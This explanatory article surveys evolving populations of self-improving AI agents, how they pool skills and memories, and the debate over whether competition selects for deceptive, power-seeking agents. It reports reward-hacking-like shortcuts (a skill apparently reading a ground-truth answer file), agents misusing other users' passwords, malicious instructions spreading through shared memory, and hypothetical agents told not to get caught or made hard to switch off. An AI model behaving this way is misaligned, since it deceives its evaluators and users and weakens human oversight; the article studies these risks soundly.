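# Populations of self-improving AI agents: shared strategies, cooperation, norms, coalitions and collusion

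## What makes a group of AI agents an evolving population

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps. To deal with a bug report, for example, it opens files, edits them, runs the program and responds to the error messages. Some agents also use their results to change themselves, by rewriting their own instructions, their notes, or the code that runs them. When many of these self-improving agents copy from one another and the ones that do well are kept, the group is an evolving population like those biologists study. Its members vary, pass on traits, and stay or go depending on how well they do.

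An evolving population of AI agents can develop habits that nobody designed into any individual agent. These habits could be welcome, such as sharing a useful tool, or unwelcome, such as covering for one another's mistakes. Which habits spread depends on what can change in the agents, how changes pass between them, and what determines which agents remain.

### The model and its harness

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, runs tools and keeps the loop going until the task is complete. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also writes an agent as a pair, aᵢ = (mᵢ, hᵢ), where m is the model and h is the harness. By this definition, an agent evolves whenever either part changes. Ten agents can therefore run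 on the same model and still differ, and an agent can improve a lot without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model). A fixed model is one whose weights don't change during a study, even if the prompt or memory around it does.

An agent can improve through changes to its weights, harness code, prompt or memory. The Self-Challenging Agent, a system covered in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), invents coding problems, solves them, and trains its weights on the attempts that worked. An agent might change its harness code by adding a better editing tool. The prompt is the standing instructions the model reads before it starts, and the memory is a store of notes on earlier attempts. Zong and colleagues treat memory as part of the harness, but this section lists it separately because it changes faster than code. Gao and colleagues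 count a change as evolution only if it lasts, which excludes a correction that an agent follows for one conversation and then loses.

### One cycle of self-improvement

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest worked example. The system starts with a single coding agent that has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The agent attempts tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems with automatic checks, and the system records what it did. The agent then reads its own logs, diagnoses a weakness and proposes one feature that might fix it. The system gives the proposal back to the agent as an ordinary programming task, except that the agent edits its own code. This produces a new agent alongside the old one. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. If the new agent no longer runs or can no longer edit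 code, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system adds it to an archive, from which it selects the parents of later agents.

Over 80 rounds, each adding one new agent, the score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the 30-point gain came entirely from changes to the harness. Newer models have long since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the absolute score matters little now.

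Testing matters because agents often make themselves worse. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that rewrites its code while running, including the code that does the rewriting. In 100 trials on a set of mathematics problems, performance dropped at some point in 92, and 14 ended with lower performance than they started with. Four crashed, typically after the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself. Most runs recovered because the agent could see its score and go back to an earlier version.

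The quality of the test therefore limits how much the loop can improve the agents. *Agentic Evolution*, the Sico Team's survey of roughly 300 papers, finds the strongest results for unsupervised improvement where there is a deterministic check independent of the system being tested. Where agents grade themselves or rely on a rough proxy, the gains shrink and can turn into losses over successive rounds.

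### Lewontin's three conditions

A loop of this kind makes a better agent, but an evolving population requires more. The usual criteria come from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced evolution by natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ (transmission), and some of those traits lead to more offspring than others (selection). These conditions do not require genes, so they can apply to anything that makes copies, including software.

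Suppose ten coding agents run on the same model. Four run the project's tests before submitting a repair and solve 50% of their tasks, while the six that don't run the tests solve 40%. After each round, a developer replaces all ten with copies of the current agents, made in proportion to their scores. The ratio of testers to non-testers starts at four to six and grows by a factor of 50/40, or 1.25, every round. Ignoring chance, testers are in the majority after two rounds and hold between eight and nine of the ten places after ten rounds. The population can change this way even if no agent wants it to or changes during its own lifetime.

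Selection can spread the habit only if all of these conditions hold. If all ten agents ran the tests, selection would have no differences to act on. If every new copy started from the original harness, the habit would disappear with the agent that had it. If the developer copied agents at random, the share of testers would change only by chance. The habit can also spread without selection if the model that rewrites the harness tends to add a test step to most copies it makes. This is mutation bias, and on a graph of the population it can look just like selection. To tell them apart, an experimenter can run the same population again with random copying and see whether the habit still spreads.

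The Darwin Gödel Machine meets all three conditions, though its selection is mild. Weak agents stay in the archive as long as they can still edit code. A high score raises an agent's chance of becoming a parent, and that chance falls as the agent accumulates working offspring but never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version that always built on the latest agent. The archive did better because a mediocre agent sometimes had a feature that proved useful much later. The Gödel Agent also modifies itself, but it is not a population because Yin and colleagues ran six separate improvement cycles for each task and nothing passed between them.

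Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits spread. That depends on what the benchmark, developer or customer rewards, and researchers disagree about whether competition between AI systems will favour harmful traits.

### Two differences from biology

A copy of an agent inherits the notes, tools and habits that its parent picked up at work, many of which the parent chose after reading its own logs. Animals do not pass on the strength they build through use, and biological mutations are not chosen for their expected benefit, so agents may cover in one round what would take organisms many generations. Copies inherit shortcuts just as readily. When Yin and colleagues lifted the restrictions on their agent, its score on the mathematics problems rose from 64.2% to 90.6%, mainly because it had started asking a stronger model for help. That counts as an improvement on the benchmark, and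 any copy would have inherited the habit.

Unlike animals, which get nearly all their genes from their parents, agents can also copy from others they are not related to, for example by reading their notes. In SiriuS, another system that Gao and colleagues describe, agents with different specialities learn from a common library of successful attempts, and Group-Evolving Agents pool logs and failures across a whole group. In the example of the ten coders, a shared note to "run the tests first" could reach everyone in a single round without any agent leaving more copies than another, so counting descendants would not detect its spread.

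It is less certain how well traits transfer between agents in practice. The features that evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine carried over to other models, but Zhang and colleagues note that a testing tool tuned to one setup may confuse an agent in another. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that agents often fail to pass newly acquired knowledge on to other agents.

### Do the agents change, and do they affect one another?

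Most experiments in this field can be sorted by whether the agents change during the study and whether one agent's result depends on what the others do.

| | Results independent of other agents | Results depend on other agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents stay the same** | One model reasons step by step through mathematics problems | Several models debate the same problems before answering |
| **Agents change** | Darwin Gödel Machine: agents rewrite their harness, and each takes the benchmark alone | Richelieu: an agent for the board game Diplomacy adds to its memory by playing against itself |

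Both examples with unchanging agents come from the baselines in Yin and colleagues, who took the figures from earlier work. The lone reasoner got 28.0% correct and the debate got 39.0%. Interaction improved accuracy but did not change any agent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement multi-agent orchestration.

Evidence from one cell is a poor guide to another. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that agents can improve and that the improvements accumulate, but its agents never had an opportunity to help or cheat anyone. A fixed model's cooperation in a negotiation is evidence of the habits it learned in training, but not of whether a cooperative variant would survive twenty rounds of copying the highest earners. Richelieu changes and faces opponents, but it is still not an evolving population, because it is a single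 line of descent playing against itself. Skill gained that way may not carry over to play with unfamiliar agents, a danger that Zong and colleagues list as partner overfitting.

### Payoffs, equilibria and social dilemmas

When an agent's results depend on other agents, which agent is better can change with who the others are and what they do. In game theory, an agent's payoff is what it gets, given its own choice and everyone else's. Suppose two coding agents, A and B, each solve five tasks a day. Either can write up its repairs for the other to read. Writing takes the author two tasks' worth of time and saves the reader three. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

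| | B writes up its repairs | B keeps them to itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes up its repairs** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A keeps them to itself** | 8, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A solves two more tasks by keeping quiet than by writing, and the same holds for B. Both keeping quiet is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Yet both would do better if both wrote. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (here, keeping quiet) but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

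Selection can lead a population to the same outcome without any agent reasoning about it. Suppose a share p of a large population write up their repairs, and agents are paired at random. A writer can expect to complete 3 + 3p tasks and a non-writer 5 + 3p. Non-writers are always two tasks ahead, so if a developer copies agents by individual score, the share of writers falls. The population's average score is 5 + p, so it falls from six towards five even though every round of selection picks the better performers. This cannot happen when agents take a benchmark alone, because their scores don't depend on which other agents are in the population.

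The result depends on random pairing and individual scoring. A developer who kept or dropped whole teams would favour teams of writers. Changing the payoffs is another remedy. Zong and colleagues describe MAC-SPGG, a training method whose reward discourages agents from free-riding on others' contributions.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that learners improve faster against other learners predates language models. Zong and colleagues cite Daniel Hillis's 1990 work on simulated parasites that evolved along with their hosts, and AlphaStar, a 2019 strategy-game system that trained in a league of rivals and past versions of itself.

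For self-improving language-model agents, the idea first appeared as a suggestion in a list of future directions. In a few sentences under the heading "Collective Intelligence", Yin and colleagues propose that several Gödel Agents could treat one another as part of the environment and model one another with game theory. They report no experiment testing this.

The 2025 surveys covered collective improvement more fully, but mostly as a way to build better teams. Fang and colleagues describe "Multi-Agent Self-Evolving", in which a population of agents keeps refining its prompts, memory, tool use and patterns of interaction. They call full autonomy of this kind a long-term goal. In their formal version, an optimiser searches for A* = arg max O(A; I), the configuration A with the highest score O on the inputs I, where A can be an entire team. Because the team has a single score, its members have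 no separate payoffs, so the formula cannot represent a conflict of interest between them. Gao and colleagues devote a section to multi-agent evolution, covering changes to a team's membership, coordination and shared knowledge. They also note that nobody had explored whether unsafe behaviour spreads when agents learn from each other.

By August 2026 there was enough work on mutual adaptation for Zong and colleagues to devote a survey to it, where earlier surveys had treated it as a subtheme. Their definition requires more than teamwork. At least two parts of a system must change, and each must put pressure on how the other changes next. The systems they cover include attackers and defenders that train against each other, and researcher and engineer agents that accumulate experience from one project to the next. Results pooled across papers show gains in most settings, but the gains shrink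 as the systems approach a plateau.

Agents have also begun to help make better models. PostTrainBench, a benchmark in the same survey, tests whether an agent can independently carry out the later stages of a language model's training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a loop in which agents produce new training data by acting in the world and interacting with each other. Few systems yet revise the rules of their own joint evolution. Zong and colleagues single out RQGM, in which the agents that do the tasks and the evaluators that judge them evolve together, while another agent uses feedback from both to steer what happens next.

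## How agents pool what they have learned

In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent passes what it learns only to its descendants. The system draws one parent at a time from its archive, and that parent reads only its own test logs, so the archive grows into a tree. Two agents on different branches can coexist for a whole run, which takes about two weeks, without learning anything from each other.

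On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the scores recovered both times. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single string, and to make several attempts at a repair and have a model pick the best. On Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

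Later systems changed how the tree of agents grows. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates a parent by all its descendants. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

Isolated branches of agents repeat each other's work. If one branch develops a good search tool and another develops a good test runner, no agent has both until one branch also develops the tool it lacks.

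### Group-Evolving Agents

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets agents on different branches read one another's records. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents change by rewriting their harness, and an archive keeps every version that still works. But Group-Evolving Agents picks a group of parents each round and gives every parent the whole group's experience.

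The choice of parents depends on how well an agent does and how unusual it is. The system records which test tasks agent i has solved as a row of ones and zeros, zᵢ. The distance between two agents is

d(i, j) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖),

which is 0 if they solve exactly the same tasks and 1 if they have no solved task in common. An agent's novelty, nov(i), is its average distance to its nearest neighbours, of which the experiments used four. Its score is

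score(i) = αᵢ × √nov(i),

where αᵢ is its performance on coding tasks. The square root softens the effect of novelty, so that performance counts for more.

In a simplified example with four tasks and a single nearest neighbour, agent A solves the first three tasks, (1, 1, 1, 0), and agent B solves the last two, (0, 0, 1, 1). They have one solved task in common, so the fraction in the formula is 1/(√3 × √2) = 0.41 and the distance is 0.59. The square root of 0.59 is 0.77, so A scores 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58 and B scores 0.50 × 0.77 = 0.38. If agent C then joins the archive and solves the first two tasks, (1, 1, 0, 0), A's novelty falls to 0.18 because C is so similar to it, and A's score falls to 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32. B's score stays at 0.38, which is now higher than A's even though A solves more tasks.

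The agents with the highest scores become the parents. The system collects the changes each parent has made to its own code, plus the full record of one task that parent failed: the attempted solution, every tool call and the test result. These go into a pool that every parent receives. A reflection step reads the pool and writes instructions for each parent about its tools, workflow or prompts. Each parent turns its instructions into a patch to its own code, and the system tests the result. Each child starts from one parent's code but can take ideas from the other parents.

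Weng and colleagues compared this with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents with the same models. On SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, the best agent scored 71.0% with sharing and 56.7% without. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Nine new tools accounted for most of the progress on SWE-bench. The best agent with sharing had eight of them. The best agent without sharing had five, although the other four had all appeared on other branches of its tree.

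### How much of the gain comes from sharing

The groups in these experiments had only two members, so the results provide little evidence about pooling among dozens of agents. The two systems differ both in how they choose parents and in what those parents read, and either difference could have helped.

The result is expensive to check, because a full run of either system cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. The best evidence of how much runs vary comes from *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which reran Group-Evolving Agents with cheaper models. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the best agents of two runs solved 43 and 41. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the best agents of three runs solved 54, 51 and 49. These differences are between 3 and 8 percentage points, while the two systems differed by 14 and 20 points in Weng and colleagues' comparison, so chance alone probably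 does not explain the gap.

The other evidence for sharing is weaker. The best sharing agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the best agent from the tree on nine, but a child that reads two agents' records naturally ends up with more ancestors than a child that reads one. Together, the top five sharing agents drew on 18 earlier agents and the top five from the tree on 16, so most of the tree's useful work had survived but was spread across several good agents.

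Weng and colleagues also broke agents' code on purpose and counted the rounds until it worked again. In five trials, the group took 1.4 rounds on average and a lone agent took 5. They paired each broken agent with a healthy one from its original group, so the group could read the healthy agent's patches and logs. The result shows that one agent can pass a fix to another, but the experiment didn't test groups whose members all have the same fault.

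### What the population can solve and its best agent cannot

Yan and colleagues compared the tasks a population of agents solves with those its best agent solves. They define population coverage as the share of tasks that at least one agent in the population solves. In one of their runs of Group-Evolving Agents, the best agent solved 43 of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and other agents solved nine that it failed, bringing the population's total to 52.

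Some of that gap is luck, because a model does not give the same answer every time. Twenty equally skilled agents will together solve more tasks than any one of them does. When Yan and colleagues tested a single finished agent five times on the Polyglot tasks, it averaged 92.0% per run but solved every task at least once across the five runs. Coverage therefore overstates how much distinct skill the agents have to pool.

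Population-Centered Evolution changes what a parent agent learns before it modifies itself. The system picks a parent and a task, then gathers every agent's record on that task. A program counts the outcomes. A model then compares the successful and failed attempts, along with the code changes behind them, and writes a summary containing the counts, an observation of at most 60 words about what separates the agents, and up to three files worth checking. A further step checks the observation against the parent's code and logs, then proposes one change.

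One of the tasks was django-12209, a bug in the Django web framework. Of 17 records, six showed a correct repair, ten an empty submission and one a change to the tests alone. The older method had used a single failed record, and its diagnosis was that the agent missed some cases and should verify its work more carefully. Comparing all 17 records showed that the model's output had been cut off in attempts with different outcomes, and that extra retries had not reliably prevented empty submissions. The new diagnosis was that the parent's code could end an attempt without checking that a repair existed. The child gained that check and a limited number of further tries.

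Yan and colleagues gave both methods the same models, starting harness and rule for choosing parents, so their comparison is better controlled than the earlier one with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| | Group-Evolving Agents | Population-Centered Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Polyglot, 225 tasks | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Coverage minus best agent, SWE-bench | 14.2 points | 10.0 points |
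| Coverage minus best agent, Polyglot | 14.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Tokens used, SWE-bench | 2.98 billion | 1.92 billion |
| Tokens used, Polyglot | 0.99 billion | 0.41 billion |

The coverage figures are averages over two runs of each method on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, and the other rows come from one main run each. The best agent from each run of the new method outperformed the best agent from every run of the old one. The number of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, fell by 36% and 59% because the evolved agents' attempts were much shorter.

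The evidence for the new method is stronger on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. On 165 Polyglot tasks not used in the evolution, the new method's agent solved 160 and the old method's solved 149. On 140 SWE-bench tasks also not used in the evolution, the new method's agent solved 102 and the old method's solved 98, but each agent was tested only once, so the difference could easily be chance. The new method's agent had a clearer lead on a separate set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, solving 70.3% compared with 65.3% over five tests.

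Yan and colleagues also measured how often a child solved a task that both its selected parents had failed but some earlier agent had solved. On Polyglot, this happened 72.9% of the time with the new method and 44.6% with the old. On SWE-bench, the averages were 35.6% and 33.1%, and the results of individual runs overlapped, so there is little sign that the new method helped children learn more from the wider population on that benchmark.

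Giving the diagnosing model more material helped little by itself. In one Polyglot run, Yan and colleagues gave it a separate summary of every agent's record but no comparison across agents. The best agent solved 56 of 60 tasks, compared with 54 under ordinary group evolution. Every version that included a comparison reached 59 or 60. These were single runs, but they suggest that the benefit comes from seeing what the agents' failures have in common.

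### Shared notes

Agents can also learn from one another without rewriting their harness. In *CORAL*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared folder for attempted solutions, notes and reusable procedures. The model stayed fixed and all four agents worked until the end. Each agent decided which earlier attempt to build on, so selection acted on the solutions.

One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. The best known result had been 1,363 cycles. A single agent got to 1,350, and four agents sharing a folder got to 1,103. About a third of attempts built on another agent's code, and those attempts led to two thirds of the new records. However, an agent has most reason to borrow code when that code holds the current record, and starting from the record makes a new one more likely no matter who wrote the code.

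Qu and colleagues therefore also compared the group with the best of four agents working separately, and the group won on all three tasks they tried. The comparison matches the number of agents but perhaps not the number of attempts. The group made 596 attempts on the cycle-counting task and a typical single agent made 56, so four separate agents would have made about 220. The group may have won partly because sharing kept its members going for longer. Note-taking also matters for an agent working alone. A single agent that could not write notes or procedures finished at 1,601 cycles.

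In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), three agents explore separate copies of Minecraft and sort their notes before sharing them. At the end of each game day, each agent separates notes that concern only itself, such as where it left a chest, from lessons that would apply anywhere. Every two days, a model merges the group's lessons. It combines duplicates, marks lessons that several agents have confirmed, and checks whether two conflicting lessons might hold under different conditions, such as day and night. The agents also share the programs they have written, without changes, and only a program's author can revise it.

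Yuan and colleagues ran the system on four models. Agents obtained obsidian, a late-game material, with all four models and entered the Nether, an advanced region, with three. They also died less often than agents that ran on the same model without lasting memory, reflection or a skill library. That comparison tests all of the system's additions together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sharing. A new group on a different model also survived better and got further when it started with what an earlier group had learned.

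### Libraries shared between users

Companies can connect their agents so that a thousand copies of the same assistant, each serving a different customer, don't each have to discover the same workaround. One way to do this is with a shared library of skills, which are written procedures, sometimes with code attached, that an agent loads when a task calls for them. The library evolves as skills vary, are copied by agents, and are kept or removed according to some rule, while the agents' underlying model stays the same.

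*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six days. Each night, a model grouped the records of the agents' work that day by the skill involved, compared successes with failures, and proposed a revised skill or a new one. The system then ran the old and new versions on relevant tasks and kept the new one only if it did better. The success rate rose from 22.7% to 34.5% on search tasks, from 11.6% to 21.8% on creative tasks, and from 54.0% to 60.3% on social tasks such as summarising messages.

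Across four kinds of task, the model proposed new text 19 times, and the nightly test accepted six of the proposals. Each published score is for the best library found up to that point, so the scores could not have fallen. The experiment also had no comparison with each user's agent learning alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from other users.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, a shared note might tell a coding agent to look up the user's naming rule, while the rule itself stays in that user's memory. On web tasks with 20 simulated users, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model.

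The gain from sharing depended on how much relevant experience the user's own agent already had. For one model, sharing added 4.10 points when the agent had no experience of a website, 1.30 points when it had experience relevant to about half of the tasks, and nothing when it had experience relevant to almost all of them. The gain also depended on good examples. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, the sharing agents lost 5.90 points and the others lost 1.53. The 4.37-point difference is about as large as the whole benefit of sharing. This is a problem for deployed systems, where most of the pooled experience will be agents' own attempts.

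### Faults spread through the same channels as fixes

Weng and colleagues tested whether a healthy agent could help repair a broken one. It matters just as much whether a broken agent can damage a healthy one. Testing should catch a fault that stops an agent from working or lowers its score, but it will miss one that leaves the score unchanged and will favour one that raises it.

An example from Ma and colleagues may be a fault of this last kind. The task was to write a program that detects objects in images. Following a revised skill, the agent looked for nearby files when an expected one was missing, and found one called gt_boxes.json. Ma and colleagues present this as improved robustness, but "gt" commonly stands for "ground truth", so the file may have held the correct answers. If it did, the nightly test would have rewarded the shortcut and the library would have passed it to every user.

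A bias can also outlast its cause. *Memory Contagion* (2026) describes agents whose evaluator favors long answers. These agents store their long answers as examples of success, and later agents that read the examples also write long answers, even when their own evaluator doesn't favor length. The bias spreads mainly through the content of the memories rather than the way agents search for them. It does not appear in every system.

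Stored answers and skills can mislead an agent even without an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) finds that when an agent keeps adding its own answers to a memory, a majority of wrong past answers can mislead it as an adversary would. *EvoGuard* (2026) describes the same danger in skills that an agent rewrites after every task. Some rewrites did worse than the version they replaced, so an agent that adopts every rewrite lets the skill drift in ways that nobody chose. In *SkillFlow* (2026), wrong skills from early on kept harming later work, and a small library that agents kept revising did better than a large collection of separate entries.

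A correct lesson can do harm too, if conditions change. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a spreadsheet task in which an agent with a learned playbook solved the clean version but failed a messier one, while an agent with no playbook solved the messy version from general ability. Shared memory increases this risk, because the agent that reads a note may be working in different conditions from the one that wrote it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a simple case in which one agent updates a customer's address and another keeps using the old one.

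Mixing up users can be more serious than using a stale note. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) put several users' passwords in one shared memory and tracked which accounts the agents changed. Agents used another person's password mainly when the memory held no password of the user's own for that app and described the other person's password as the user's. Labelling each password with its owner removed much of the danger. But source labels did not stop some of Hu and colleagues' agents from applying other users' preferences, even though the instructions also told them not to.

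Deliberate attacks use the same routes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites evidence that malicious instructions spread more readily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that selection across a population can override the safety properties of individual agents.

Fixes spread more easily than faults in systems that test each update before applying it, but only for the qualities the test measures. A memory that accepts every new entry gives fixes no such advantage.

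### Whether sharing makes agents alike

The coding experiments show no loss of variety in what agents can do when they all read the same lessons, although such sharing may reduce the variety that makes pooling useful. In Yan and colleagues' SWE-bench runs, population coverage was 85.0% with population-wide summaries and 84.2% with sharing between pairs.

Ancestry narrowed much more. A single agent from the second round was a parent of all 16 later children in one Polyglot run of Population-Centered Evolution, and of 30 out of 36 in another. Sharing is not the only cause, since one agent was also a parent of 14 of the 16 later children in a run of Group-Evolving Agents. The narrowing did not hurt performance on this benchmark, since both Population-Centered Evolution runs completed 59 or 60 of the 60 tasks. However, a benchmark that a population can nearly complete is poorly suited to detecting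 harm from lost variety. That harm would appear when the tasks changed and the population had lost unusual traits that would have helped.

Qu and colleagues measured variety by comparing the keywords in the titles of their four agents' attempts. On the cycle-counting task, the average overlap between two agents was 0.43, meaning that both had used 43% of the keywords that either had used. They take this as a sign of diversity, but if two agents' lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.43 means that about 60% of each agent's keywords also appear in the other's list. All four agents also ended at exactly 1,103 cycles, so the group had converged, although it had explored more than one agent would.

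Agents that only talk to one another also converge. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) tracked the opinions of groups of agents over several rounds. The groups lost more variety than the same agents did alone, and ended up with more extreme views. But the agents working alone still lost 44% of their variety, and no rule about who talks to whom could have prevented that loss. It resembles mutation bias, in which a model that repeatedly rewrites text pulls it towards the model's own tendencies, whether or not other agents are involved.

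Using several different models may not be enough to prevent agents from converging. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no noticeable benefit from mixing models or from repeating runs with different random seeds. Including people may work better. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes search tasks in which groups of humans and AI agents did better than groups of AI agents alone and kept more variety. It also notes that human cultures tend to become less varied as they refine what already works, so some convergence comes with building on success.

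### Sharing that costs the agents nothing

No agent in these evolving populations has to decide whether to help another. In Group-Evolving Agents and Population-Centered Evolution, a program collects every agent's records and passes them on. SkillClaw uploads records in the background. The agents take their tests alone, so they can't bargain, free-ride or gain from misleading anyone. The experiments show that pooled experience can be useful, but they don't test whether agents would choose to pool it.

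The way Group-Evolving Agents chooses parents creates a hidden conflict of interest. Only two agents become parents each round, and an agent's score depends partly on how different it is from the rest. In the worked example, agent A lost almost half its score when a similar agent, C, joined, although A had become no worse at its tasks. An agent that shares its best tool makes its rivals both stronger and more like itself. If some agents could keep their records private while reading everyone else's, the system would tend to copy those agents more often, whether or not they were trying to be copied.

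The two coders face this dilemma when they decide whether to write up their repairs. The software removes the choice by requiring every agent to write. Agents that work for rival companies would not be under such a requirement, and their owners might gain by taking from a common library without adding to it, or by adding lessons that mislead competitors.

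## Whether competition will select for harmful agents

Companies that run rival agents will keep the ones that bring in business and replace the others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this kind of competition will produce agents that deceive people, gather power and become hard to switch off, even if no developer sets out to build them. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in PNAS in April 2026. The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have disputed Hendrycks's argument, and Boudry has also disputed the PNAS paper.

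In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish organisms and selfish software, but he doubts that AI development works like natural selection.

### Four premises

The argument needs all of these premises:

1. AI agents differ, and new agents resemble the ones that came before them.
2. Competition determines which agents people copy and which they drop.
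3. Selfish or deceptive traits help agents win.
4. People do not control the selection.

If all four hold, selfish agents make up a larger share of the population after each round of copying. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies and between armies could be enough to cause this.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent doesn't have to intend this. A lion that kills another male's cubs has more cubs of its own, whether or not it understands why. The definition is broad enough that Hendrycks says an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly. An experiment could therefore find agents that are selfish in his sense without finding any that want power.

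Hendrycks gives an example of how selection might work. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents do the same thing on most days. When breaking the law would be profitable and nobody would notice, the second agent does better, and competitors copy it. Hendrycks expects agents to spread for other bad reasons too. People will keep an agent that is hard to remove from their daily operations, and they may adopt one that only looks useful.

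### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without that control.

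The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of breeding, since Zhang and colleagues chose the coding tests that its agents had to pass. Tierra, a program by the ecologist Tom Ray, is an example of an ecosystem. It contained small programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that shorter programs that copied faster took over first. Parasites, which needed other programs in order to reproduce, appeared next, followed by parasites of the parasites and defences against them. Ray designed none of these. Tierra ran inside a closed simulation, so an ecosystem scenario does not require agents to escape onto the internet, only that nobody chooses the winners.

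### Family trees and borrowed parts

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but object that these conditions are easy to meet. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions along which a population can be more or less typical of natural selection. In a typical case, copying is accurate but not perfect, variations are small, offspring inherit from a few parents, and success depends on inherited features more than on luck.

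AI development differs on several of these dimensions. Engineers borrow from rival products, redesign large parts from scratch and choose changes whose effects they can partly predict. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less as lines of descent mix in this way.

Hendrycks had already answered part of this objection. His argument requires only that each generation resemble the last, which it does if developers imitate earlier agents or reuse their training data. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry even treat inherited learning and deliberate redesign as reasons for alarm, because both speed up evolution, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

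Borrowing can separate useful traits from harmful ones, but it can also spread the harmful ones. A developer can copy a rival's search tool but not the rival's dishonest sales script. If the dishonest script is what wins customers, though, developers will copy that too. The objection makes it harder to predict the future of AI from family trees, but it doesn't show that harmful traits will fail to spread.

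### Safety as a selling point

Hendrycks believes AI has become less safe over its history. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Modern systems learn for themselves, perform far better, and have abilities that their makers discover only after release. He thinks developers accepted this loss of control because they were competing on performance.

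Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made other dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources per unit of energy. In both industries, customers' preferences, regulation and legal liability made unsafe designs expensive.

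They concede that AI differs in two respects. It has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known ways of failing, and engineers do not fully understand how it produces its results. Another difference matters for selection, because customers can penalize only the failures they notice. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but the buyer of an agent's work may never learn that some of it was wrong.

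*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's longer answer to the PNAS paper, adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had pointed out that selection continues after a model leaves the company. A developer may favour docile systems, while a social media platform favours whatever holds people's attention and criminals favour whatever gets past a filter. Boudry calls this breeding by people with bad aims, and compares it to tobacco companies designing addictive cigarettes. This description helps to show whom a regulator should go after, but it does not make the resulting systems less harmful.

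### Tame dogs and chess programs

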